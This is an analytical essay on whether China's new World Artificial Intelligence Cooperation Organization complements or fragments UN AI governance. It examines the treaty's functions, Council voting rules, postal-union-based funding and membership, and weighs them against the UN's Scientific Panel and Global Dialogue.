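# Does a new international AI organisation fragment global AI governance or complement the United Nations?

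## The UN's AI institutions and the bodies outside them

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental organisation outside the United Nations system, with its headquarters in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 states signed its founding treaty there on 16 July 2026. Nine days earlier, the UN had closed the first session of its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, opened the Geneva meeting and attended the signing in Shanghai. Under the treaty, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO is independent and follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Governments and scholars disagree about whether such a body fragments global AI governance or complements the institutions that the UN has just built.

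Global AI governance means the rules, standards and regular meetings through which governments, and to a lesser degree companies and scientists, deal with AI across borders. Fragmentation is the division of one policy field among several institutions. A divided field can work well enough, but fragmentation does harm when the institutions' rules conflict, when they duplicate each other's work or when their members form opposed camps. A body complements others if it does work they leave undone, or contributes to theirs, without contradicting their rules. Scholars of international relations use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions that govern the same subject with none ranked above the others.

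Suppose one organisation publishes a safety test for medical chatbots in English. If a second organisation adapts the test to Swahili and sends its results back to the first, it complements the first organisation's work. If it instead writes a rival English test that fails answers the first test requires, a manufacturer has to build two products or choose which test to pass, and the field has fragmented in the harmful sense. In both cases the two organisations form a small regime complex, because neither can overrule the other.

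Diplomats already argue in these terms about existing organisations. In August 2025, on the same morning that it created the Global Dialogue, the UN General Assembly voted 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions, for a text on cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics. The United States cast the only vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, and its delegate objected that such coordination duplicated the UN's own efforts.

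### How the UN built its AI machinery

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, which adopted its first two resolutions devoted to civilian AI in 2024. The United States drafted Resolution 78/265 of 21 March, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. China drafted Resolution 78/311 of 1 July, on helping developing countries build AI capacity, meaning the skills, computing power and institutions to use the technology and have a say in it. Both passed without a vote, and neither created an institution.

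The push for institutions came partly from an expert advisory body on AI, which Guterres appointed in 2023 and which published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, the following year. Natorski (2025) recounts in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the advisers found hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles, but no comprehensive and representative framework to coordinate them. Natorski calls it a paradox that so many frameworks existed while only a few states took part continuously in the important ones. On 22 September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to a broader declaration called the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, member states committed themselves to a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance, but they took another eleven months to agree on what the two would do.

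The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), by consensus on 26 August 2025, setting the terms for a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations and still regarded capacity-building as a core priority. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, emphasised the panel's scientific independence and a dialogue open to participants beyond governments.

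Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can direct the UN's own affairs but can only make recommendations to states. Resolution 79/325 therefore requires the UN to run two AI bodies but places no duty on any government or company that builds or uses AI, and neither body can add one. The Assembly limited both bodies to civilian AI and gave them little money, asking the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and inviting voluntary contributions. It also did not reserve AI governance for the UN or set up a procedure for approving AI bodies founded elsewhere, so a state does not breach the resolution merely by joining WAICO. If WAICO harms the UN's work, it will be through its own actions or the way governments use it.

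### The Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff may not serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and members must continue to do so. Two current members come from each of the United States, China and Germany. The Co-Chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

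The Panel's members review existing research and publish one summary report a year, with shorter thematic briefs where they see a need. The Co-Chairs also take questions and views from the General Assembly up to twice a year. The Assembly wanted reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can tell governments how strong the evidence for a danger is but leaves them to choose the remedy. The Panel has no power to demand data from a company or inspect a model.

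The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). In the preliminary report, the panel described an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers need evidence before they decide but may get it too late to act. It found that reliable ways of keeping control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. It also reported that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, while most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

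The Panel's pages on governance are the most relevant to WAICO. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from legislation to companies' voluntary commitments, and judged them fragmented and concentrated at the corporate level. It also listed places where AI developers, governments and scientists already talk, including the AI summits that began at Bletchley in Britain, the standards bodies, the OECD and the network of AI safety institutes. The list includes the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), an annual event in Shanghai that is separate from WAICO. The Panel described each venue as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for a continuous dialogue open to all, and described this option as complementary.

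The UN's own scientists described the field as fragmented two weeks before WAICO existed, but they did not propose folding the other venues into the UN. The Panel conceded that evidence on whether governance instruments work in practice "remains thin", so it cannot say whether having fewer of them would improve governance. One of its planned thematic briefs is due to cover that subject.

### The Global Dialogue

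The Global Dialogue meets once a year for at most two days, alongside an existing UN conference and alternately in Geneva and New York. All member states may attend, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups. Resolution 79/325 lists seven themes, including safe and trustworthy systems, capacity gaps, human rights, open-source software and interoperability, which is the ability of different national rules and standards to work together without being identical. The Dialogue's regular output is a summary. Two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write it on their own responsibility, and governments do not negotiate its wording.

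Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. All 193 member states were invited, but Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) overstate the attendance when they write, in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, that all of them sat at the same table. Still, 163 is far more countries than any political forum on AI governance outside the UN has attracted. More than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations from outside government attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The United States, which opposes central control of AI by the UN, took part at working level, and the White House adviser who spoke for it emphasised AI adoption and economic growth.

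Six months of consultations before the session drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group of contributors to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This probably helps explain WAICO's appeal, since China presents it to other governments mainly as a way to build their own AI capability.

The Co-Chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their 18-page summary on 8 September. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), sets out the four areas where they saw convergence emerging.

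- AI holds promise for development provided that governments weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and closing them takes sustained investment and cooperation.
- Respect for human rights, and the protection of children in particular, belongs in every stage of an AI system's life.
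- Governing AI is too much for any one state, firm or organisation, and the UN can serve as a "distinctive convening platform" for making existing initiatives more coherent and complementary.

The human rights point has weaker support than the summary suggests. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, compared delegations' submitted statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. Silence in a short statement is weak evidence of opposition, and the same developing countries had accepted human rights as a theme of the Dialogue when they let Resolution 79/325 pass. The omission does show that they came to Geneva with other priorities. The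 scholars think universal access to AI, with the capacity to govern it, is the only recurring theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments.

The Co-Chairs wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", a passage highlighted in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. In September, Joris de Mooij had argued in the centre's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the UN's legitimacy comes from including every country on formally equal terms, and that this inclusiveness makes it hard to get past the lowest common denominator. A smaller body may find agreement easier, but its agreements would cover fewer states.

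The Dialogue's second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its Co-Chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea. Their task is harder than their predecessors' because Resolution 79/325 requires them to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, as input to a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. These understandings would still not be binding, but they would be the first text on AI that governments have agreed through the Dialogue.

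The review may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The resolution provides for annual sessions of the Dialogue, names venues for 2026 and 2027, and lets the General Assembly reconsider the terms of both bodies at the review. Some participants in an expert discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise took a narrower view, saying that the Panel has a three-year remit but the Dialogue's present mandate covers only one more session. On either reading, the Dialogue has a less certain future than a treaty organisation with a permanent seat.

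A change of leadership adds to the uncertainty. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and Arab News' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reported that on 4 December the Security Council had still not agreed which of eight candidates should succeed him. Enikos' *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported that Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the Council's tenth informal poll, with eleven votes in favour and four against. The General Assembly makes the appointment, but only on the Council's recommendation, which any of the five permanent members can veto, so eleven votes are enough only if none of the four against becomes a veto. The next Secretary-General will have to find staff for the Panel and the Dialogue within a tight budget, and will propose the next 40 scientists if the Assembly continues the Panel.

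### UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union

Two UN agencies began working on AI well before the General Assembly did. UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021 with the support of all 193 of its then member states. The Recommendation covers human rights, the environment, education and data, among other subjects, and advises against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. It is not binding. UNESCO follows it up mostly with practical help, such as a questionnaire that governments use to assess how ready their laws and institutions are for AI.

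The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for telecommunications. Governments and companies write technical standards there, including methods for testing AI systems. Compliance is voluntary unless a state makes a standard part of its law. The ITU also runs the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva. In July 2026 it added an AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include heads of state and government, UN officials, and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic.

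Overlap exists inside the UN too. On 10 July 2025, less than seven weeks before the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue, the ITU held an "AI Governance Dialogue" with 53 other UN entities. The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) reports participants from around 170 countries, about as many as the Global Dialogue drew a year later. To deal with the overlap, the Assembly scheduled the first Global Dialogue back-to-back with the ITU's summit so that the same delegations could attend both.

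### The bodies outside the UN

In 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first AI principles agreed between governments. The principles are voluntary, but the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, drew on them for its own a few weeks later, so a small group's text can influence countries well beyond its membership. Canada and France initiated the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which began in 2020 as a separate group that brought governments and experts together on practical projects. In 2024 its members chose to merge it with the OECD's overlapping AI work, although no higher authority could order them to. Countries outside the OECD, including India, take part in the combined partnership.

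The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023. The process produced guiding principles and a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Companies that sign up can report on their practices through a framework that the OECD runs. The framework was due for revision and was revised in May 2026, but as Tanner and colleagues point out, the G7 leaders did not mention the process in their texts when they met at Évian in June. The process has no treaty or secretariat of its own, so it depends on each year's host to keep it on the agenda.

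The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, produced the first binding international treaty on AI, a framework convention meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Signing began on 5 September 2024, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. States outside Europe can join, and Japan, Canada and Israel have signed. By mid-2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including all the G7 members, but only one ratification, the European Union's in May, according to the Council of Europe.

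That is too few for the treaty to take effect. It enters into force about three months after the fifth ratification, and at least three of the five must come from Council of Europe member states, according to the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. As of mid-2026, the treaty needed four more ratifications. Parties also have some choice over how they deal with private companies. Ukraine, for example, declared when it signed that it would take "other appropriate measures" towards them, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

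AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study how to make those tests reliable. Britain and the United States set up the first ones after the Bletchley summit of November 2023, and a year later the existing institutes and several governments without one formed an international network. Its members share methods and run joint tests, for example of how a model behaves in different languages. They make no rules, and their work is more like a laboratory's than that of the UN bodies in Geneva. The network began with ten members, not including China: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

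## What the Shanghai agreement creates

China does not belong to that network, or to the OECD, the G7 or the Council of Europe. Its own proposals for governing AI across borders go back to October 2023, when President Xi Jinping put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, traces WAICO to two of those principles: respecting national sovereignty in the use of AI, and developing AI as a global public good under the UN framework. The Initiative also supported UN discussions on setting up an international institution to govern AI, but China took the idea for WAICO directly to other governments instead.

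Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation in a speech at the 2025 WAIC, the annual Shanghai conference. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) dates the proposal to 26 July, exactly a month before the General Assembly set the terms of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Member states had already committed themselves to both in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. China therefore knew that the two UN bodies were planned when it proposed WAICO, but it cannot have acted out of disappointment with their performance.

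At first China gave few details. Ma Zhaoxu, a Foreign Ministry official, said that the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would be open to any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. Xi promoted the plan that November at the APEC summit of Pacific economies in South Korea. In June 2026 China announced that it was speeding up preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean who has written a commentary on the treaty, calls WAICO a project "devised and so far executed by one state, China".

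Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China on 16 July 2026. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and Russia sent a deputy chief of staff from its presidential office. Xi announced the organisation's creation at the opening of WAIC the next day. At the same event, Guterres called it a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO can fairly claim to be the first AI organisation founded on a treaty, but governments had been meeting since 2020 in the Global Partnership on AI, which had no founding treaty. Magliveras puts attendance at WAIC at more than 100 countries, so most of the governments represented in Shanghai that week had not signed.

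Eight more states signed at the end of the month: Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July, according to China Central Television. That brought the total to 37, most of them in Asia and Africa. Xinhua reported that on 9 November a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, put the number of founding members at 38 without naming the latest addition.

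### Signing and ratifying

Signing a treaty is usually only the first step towards joining it, although Chinese officials call every signatory a founding member. A government that signs subject to ratification endorses the text and agrees not to undermine the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. It takes on the treaty's obligations, such as paying contributions, only when it ratifies under its own national procedure. SESEC describes the eight later states as "acceding", which normally means joining in one step without having signed, but those eight did sign and so still have to ratify.

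Russia's government approved the two steps separately. In July it issued an order approving the signature and published the order on the 17th, according to the parliamentary newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta. Four months later Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a resolution accepting the agreement, according to the state news channel Vesti. The government published the resolution on 18 November. "Acceptance" has the same legal effect as ratification, and some states prefer it because their constitutions then require less parliamentary involvement.

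Twelve days earlier, on 6 November, the Standing Committee of China's legislature, the National People's Congress, had voted to ratify the agreement, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Guo said afterwards that China was the first state to ratify it.

Under Article 15, the agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China and Russia will account for two once Russia completes the formalities, so one more is needed. Russia's resolution instructs its Foreign Ministry to notify the Chinese government, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik, which suggests that China keeps the official record of who has joined. When they announced their approval, neither government said that the treaty was in force. On 9 November, Guo was still talking about setting up WAICO and promised that China would work to get it running.

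WAICO could begin work with only three members, a very low threshold; the Council of Europe's AI convention needs five. Magliveras thinks that the founders chose a small number to guarantee an early start, but sees a risk that WAICO could then wait years for the other signatories to join. Until they did, it would have a headquarters and a budget but little claim to represent the world, or even the states that signed.

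Ratification also affects who runs WAICO. SESEC reported in August that the organisation was still settling its leadership. Its governing Council cannot formally meet until the treaty is in force, so any director or staff working in Shanghai before then would be preparing an organisation that does not yet legally exist.

### What WAICO is for

Article 2 sets out four purposes, according to Magliveras. The first is for members to develop and apply AI with a "human-centric approach" and make it available to all. The second is to expand international cooperation and create an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI's development. The third is to narrow the gap between countries that have AI technology and those that lack it. The fourth is to deal jointly with AI's risks while promoting safe and trustworthy systems. Few governments would object to any of these purposes, and the UN's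 resolutions contain very similar language.

Article 3 is more informative because it gives WAICO its functions and limits them to civilian AI. Magliveras sets out six:

- run a platform that matches supply and demand among member states;
- strengthen cooperation on building AI capacity;
- align and coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, promote interoperability and share good practice;
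- support cooperation in science and technology, including joint work on open-source AI;
- promote global AI governance and convergence with the UN's work;
- cooperate with other international organisations.

The matching platform is the least familiar of these. A health ministry that wants software to read chest X-rays might post its requirements there, and a company in another member state might offer a product and train the staff. SESEC links the platform to "AI+", the Chinese government's name for spreading AI through every branch of the economy. The mandates of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue include nothing similar, so here WAICO would add to the UN's new arrangements without contradicting them.

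Buying technology still affects rules, though. A ministry that installs one country's system usually adopts its data formats, safety tests and way of documenting faults, which are expensive to replace later. If most members bought from the same few suppliers, those suppliers' standards could become the common ones without a vote. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to "de facto adoption of Chinese-led standards".

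WAICO's function of aligning governance rules and technical standards is the most likely to cause conflict with other institutions. The ITU and other standards bodies already work in this area, and interoperability is one of the Global Dialogue's seven themes. Article 3 permits members to use WAICO to help each other apply existing international standards, which poorer countries often lack the engineers to do, or to agree on their own standards that conflict with the existing ones.

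This function is also what remains of Ma's original plan, in July 2025, for the organisation to start with guidelines. A year later SESEC listed the organisation's priorities as capacity-building, the matching platform and support for the UN, and in November Guo spoke of practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries. Between the proposal and the treaty, China moved the emphasis from writing rules to providing services. A service organisation has fewer occasions to contradict the UN, but the treaty still allows it to work on rules, and the members can start doing so at any time.

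WAICO, like the Panel and the Dialogue, is limited to civilian uses of AI, so it has no mandate for autonomous weapons or other military uses. Governments discuss those in other UN forums.

### The clauses on the UN

One way the agreement connects WAICO to the UN is through a general commitment to the UN Charter. The Foreign Ministry's summary refers to the Charter's purposes, while SESEC refers to its "purposes and principles", along with respect for national sovereignty and for the diversity of civilisations. The Charter distinguishes its purposes, which include peace, cooperation and the encouragement of human rights, from its principles, which include the sovereign equality of states. People disagree about how much such a commitment proves about an organisation.

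The other connection is in Article 3, which gives WAICO the function of promoting convergence with what the treaty calls the "process within the U.N. framework". WAICO's members could adjust their own rules to fit what emerges from the UN in Geneva and New York, or they could agree on a text in Shanghai and then try to persuade the UN to adopt it. The clause covers both, and does not establish that the UN's version prevails if the two differ.

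WAICO is legally an independent organisation, not a UN specialised agency like UNESCO or the ITU, which have formal agreements with the UN and report to it. WAICO could negotiate such an agreement later if both sides wanted one, and its function of cooperating with other international organisations would give it a basis for doing so. Until then, the General Assembly has no say in WAICO's budget or work, though most WAICO signatories are also members of the Assembly.

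Magliveras expects WAICO to influence the UN more than the reverse. He argues that the UN's present efforts cannot produce binding law on AI, but that WAICO might do so through binding principles and guidelines that would not need a separate treaty. He suggests that if WAICO succeeded, the UN could hardly exclude it from the Global Dialogue, and that if governments asked the Scientific Panel to draft a legal instrument, WAICO's work would have to be one of the main bases for it.

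His question about the Dialogue is fair, since participants other than governments already attend it. The scenario involving the Panel is much less likely, because the General Assembly told the Panel to be "non-prescriptive", and governments would have to rewrite that mandate before the Panel could draft law. His premise about binding rules is also doubtful. An international organisation can impose obligations on its members only where they have given it that power, and the functions he lists are to align, coordinate, promote and share, not to legislate. WAICO's members could still make common rules binding by passing them into national law or negotiating another treaty, but each government would then be deciding for itself.

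WAICO's listed functions do not include inspecting AI systems, licensing companies or punishing a member that ignores an agreed guideline. Article 5 creates only a Council and a Secretariat, so the treaty itself sets up no court, inspectorate or scientific panel. In this respect WAICO looks more like the OECD's AI work than like a regulator. It could add to existing guidelines, but as founded it could not force a company or a state to follow them.

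### The Council and its voting rule

The Council, made up of the member states, takes decisions, and the Secretariat carries them out. At its annual plenary session, the Council elects a chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Magliveras notes that the treaty does not define the chair's powers, and he expects the Council's rules of procedure to do so. The Council can also set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. This matters for the relationship with the UN because a majority could later create a standards committee, or a panel of scientists to rival the UN's, without amending the treaty.

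Article 7 requires at least two-thirds of all member states to be present for a decision. They first try to reach consensus, meaning that nobody present objects. If consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal passes with the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

With 29 members, a two-thirds quorum is 20. If exactly 20 attend and all of them vote, a proposal needs 14 votes to reach two-thirds, since 13 would be only 65%.

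| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras says 13 votes would be enough to carry a decision among 29 members. If all 20 members present vote, a two-thirds majority requires 14. Thirteen is enough if one of the 20 abstains and abstentions do not count as votes, because two-thirds of 19 is 12.7. The UN General Assembly treats abstaining members as not voting, and WAICO's Council may well do the same.

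The same detail explains his example of a WAICO that starts with three members, where he writes that two members make a quorum and a single vote in favour is enough. If both members vote, one vote is only half, so both have to agree. One vote is enough only if the other member abstains and abstentions do not count. His underlying worry that such a small WAICO would in practice be an arrangement between two governments does not depend on the exact figure.

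Those first members would also set rules that later members inherit. If China, Russia and one other state brought the treaty into force and all three voted, China and Russia would together have the two-thirds majority needed to adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations, create working groups and decide on applications from new members. States that ratified later could undo any of this, but only by consensus or with two-thirds of the votes. China has a good reason not to do this, since rules written by two governments alone would discourage the other signatories from ratifying. Whether the Council waits for more members before adopting its main rules will be an early indication of how WAICO intends to operate.

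In a larger organisation, the outcome of a vote can depend heavily on how many members attend. If only two-thirds attend, two-thirds of those members, or four-ninths of the full membership, can pass a proposal. With 38 members, that means 18 votes from the 26 present. If all 38 vote, a proposal needs 26 votes, and any 13 members can block it.

The rule counts member states without regard to their size or contributions, so Lesotho's vote carries the same weight as China's. Magliveras describes no veto. China's advantages come from hosting the headquarters, being the first to ratify, and having far more AI technology to offer than nearly all the other signatories.

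### Money

WAICO's basic income will come from members' annual contributions. Under Article 9, the Council sets each member's share using its contribution class in the Universal Postal Union (UPU), the UN agency for international mail. The Council may also consider how developed a country is and how much it can afford.

The UPU has ten contribution classes, plus one for the least developed countries. In a system of this kind, each class represents a number of units, and a country pays for the units in its class. For example, if an organisation had a budget of $6.6 million and three members, with 50, 15 and 1 units, each of the 66 units would cost $100,000, and the members would pay $5 million, $1.5 million and $100,000. If a fourth member joined, the number of units would rise and the other members would each pay less.

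Magliveras finds it unclear why the founders chose the postal model. One practical advantage is that nearly every state belongs to the UPU and already has a contribution class, so the Council would not have to negotiate a scale from scratch. Assessed contributions would also give WAICO a steadier income than the UN's two new AI bodies, which rely partly on voluntary contributions.

The agreement also allows contributions from governments, international organisations, companies, individuals and other entities, provided that the Council approves them and they do not "prejudice, restrict, distort, or alter" WAICO's purposes or functions. Magliveras presumes that "governments" means those of non-members. If the word also covers members, China could, with the Council's approval, contribute much more than its assessed share.

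Another source of funding is "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean that WAICO may charge for services. Together with the matching platform, these provisions could create conflicts of interest. For example, a company that sells AI systems could give money to WAICO while WAICO's platform puts it in touch with buyers and WAICO helps those buyers' governments align their technical standards. The treaty's condition against distortion is meant for such cases, but the Council would both approve the money and benefit from it. Much will depend on the financial regulations the Council has to adopt, and on whether it publishes donors' names and the amounts they give.

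### Joining and leaving

Any state may apply to join. Article 10 sets no requirements for a country's political system, human rights record or AI laws, which distinguishes WAICO from groups whose members select each other for shared values. But the Council must approve each application. If an application went to a vote and 38 members took part, 13 could block it.

Only states can become members, so the European Union cannot. The Council can grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations, according to SESEC. Governments that do not want to join, as well as UN agencies, could therefore follow WAICO's work as observers.

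Magliveras believes that some states will never be interested in joining, if only because they already have binding rules of their own, citing the EU and its AI Act as an example. This seems a weak explanation, because Kazakhstan and Vietnam both passed AI laws in 2025 and still signed the Shanghai agreement, and nothing in WAICO's functions would oblige a member to change its law. Governments that stay out are more likely to have political reasons.

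Leaving is also simple. Under Article 17, a member gives written notice, names a withdrawal date at least one year ahead, and pays any contributions it still owes. A government that came to think WAICO was undermining the UN could therefore leave in little more than a year, and a Council majority that wanted to adopt unpopular rules would have to consider how many members it was willing to lose.

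## The case that the UN Charter matters more than the initiator

People who see WAICO as a complement to the UN can point out that China has a single vote in WAICO's Council. They think whether WAICO does harm depends on its purposes, rules and links to the UN, rather than on China having initiated it.

None of its supporters sets out the whole argument. Chinese officials supply most of the premises, while a few scholars and columnists draw parts of the conclusion. Reconstructed in its strongest form, it runs as follows:

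1. Every intergovernmental organisation has an initiator, so having one cannot by itself count against WAICO.
2. An organisation affects other institutions through its purposes, its rules and its links with them.
3. An organisation complements the UN if it follows the Charter in its conduct as well as its declarations, admits any state that wants to join, and feeds its work into the UN's own processes.
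4. WAICO meets these conditions.
5. WAICO therefore complements the UN, and would do so equally if Norway had proposed it.

Every organisation has an initiator. Officials from the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China drafted the outline of the UN itself in 1944, at the Dumbarton Oaks estate in Washington. In a 1953 speech, President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear work.

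The conditions for complementing the UN are sensible. An organisation that follows the Charter is less likely to write rules that conflict with the UN's. Open membership makes opposing camps less likely, and feeding work into the UN reduces duplication. But an open organisation that respects the Charter could still publish a safety test that contradicts the ITU's, so the conditions lower the risk of harm but don't remove it.

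The claim that WAICO meets them is harder to assess. Its treaty sets no political test for members and makes convergence with the UN process one of the organisation's functions. The rest of the evidence must come from WAICO's conduct, but it has had little time to act.

### Who argues this way

Ma (2025) made the fullest official case for this view in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, on the day in July 2025 when China proposed WAICO. Ma promised that China would abide by the Charter, treat the UN as "the main channel in AI governance" and add to the existing work of its specialised agencies. A year later, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told Guterres that one of WAICO's three main purposes was to support the UN in its "primary role" in AI, according to *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The *Chair's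 Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), the official statement from that week's conference in Shanghai, called for attention to fragmentation and for support for the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel.

In a Chinese-language article, Jiang Tianjiao and a co-author at Fudan University (2026) describe the UN as the "main channel" of AI governance, meaning that it brings together the many mechanisms in a fragmented field and aligns their norms, with the active cooperation of other participants. The UN would be more than a technical coordinator but would not have exclusive control. This definition is looser than the phrase suggests, because it doesn't require all AI governance to run through the UN, and it is compatible with an organisation in Shanghai.

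However, the same article lists governance efforts outside the UN framework among the reasons the UN's task has become significantly harder. It blames American unilateralism and the exclusive "small circles" that some states form along ideological lines. The same reasoning would also apply to a China-led body outside the UN, unless its openness and links to the UN set it apart.

Zeng Yi, a Chinese Academy of Sciences professor who served on Guterres's AI advisory body, also said in CGTN's *Expert* (2025) that no single platform could solve every problem. Zeng said groups such as the G20 and BRICS, a bloc of large emerging economies, would deal with their own challenges, and only the UN could bring these efforts together.

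Jianyun Huang, a legal researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, comes closest to separating the organisation from the country that proposed it. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Huang notes that China made the proposal and then asks only what form the organisation should take. Huang wants a treaty body with binding safety standards, compliance monitoring, expert committees and a civil society council, with features borrowed from the IAEA, civil aviation and the CERN physics laboratory. Judging the organisation by its form can also count against WAICO, because the treaty that governments had signed eight days earlier gives it no power to monitor anyone. Huang also does not discuss how the organisation would work with the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue, and so does not defend the premise about links to the UN.

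Hasan Muhammad, a Pakistani columnist, makes the Charter argument most directly in China Economic Net's *WAICO 2026 Signals a Shift in Global Tech Governance* (2026). He writes that anchoring WAICO in the Charter keeps the discussion "grounded in international law rather than fragmented regional standards". But the Charter dates from 1945 and contains no rules on testing or licensing AI, so two organisations can both follow it and still write incompatible standards.

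Kazakhstan, a signatory, has prominently supported WAICO, though on other grounds. According to Xinhua, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership and said the organisation could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. That ambition is hard to reconcile with the UN as the main channel. *From solo to symphony* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese magazine China Today, contains the same tension. It reports Xi's recognition of the UN's central role, but ends by calling WAICO the place "where that consensus will be forged".

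### What the Charter requires of an outside organisation

Under Article 1 of the Charter, the UN's purposes are to keep the peace, develop friendly relations between nations, cooperate on economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems while encouraging respect for human rights, and be a centre for harmonising what nations do. Article 2 sets out principles for the UN and its members, including sovereign equality, good faith, the peaceful settlement of disputes and a ban on the threat or use of force. It also bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction.

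Neither article requires governments to cooperate only through the UN. A centre for harmonising their actions implies that they also act elsewhere, although it can harmonise those actions only if governments bring their work to it.

Magliveras is more concerned. He argues that AI needs global regulation and that the UN should have provided it under Articles 1 and 13. Because it has not, he expects newcomers to "usurp" the role. Article 13 tells the General Assembly to initiate studies and make recommendations that promote cooperation and develop international law. It does not reserve this task for the Assembly, so "usurp" may fairly describe the politics but not the law.

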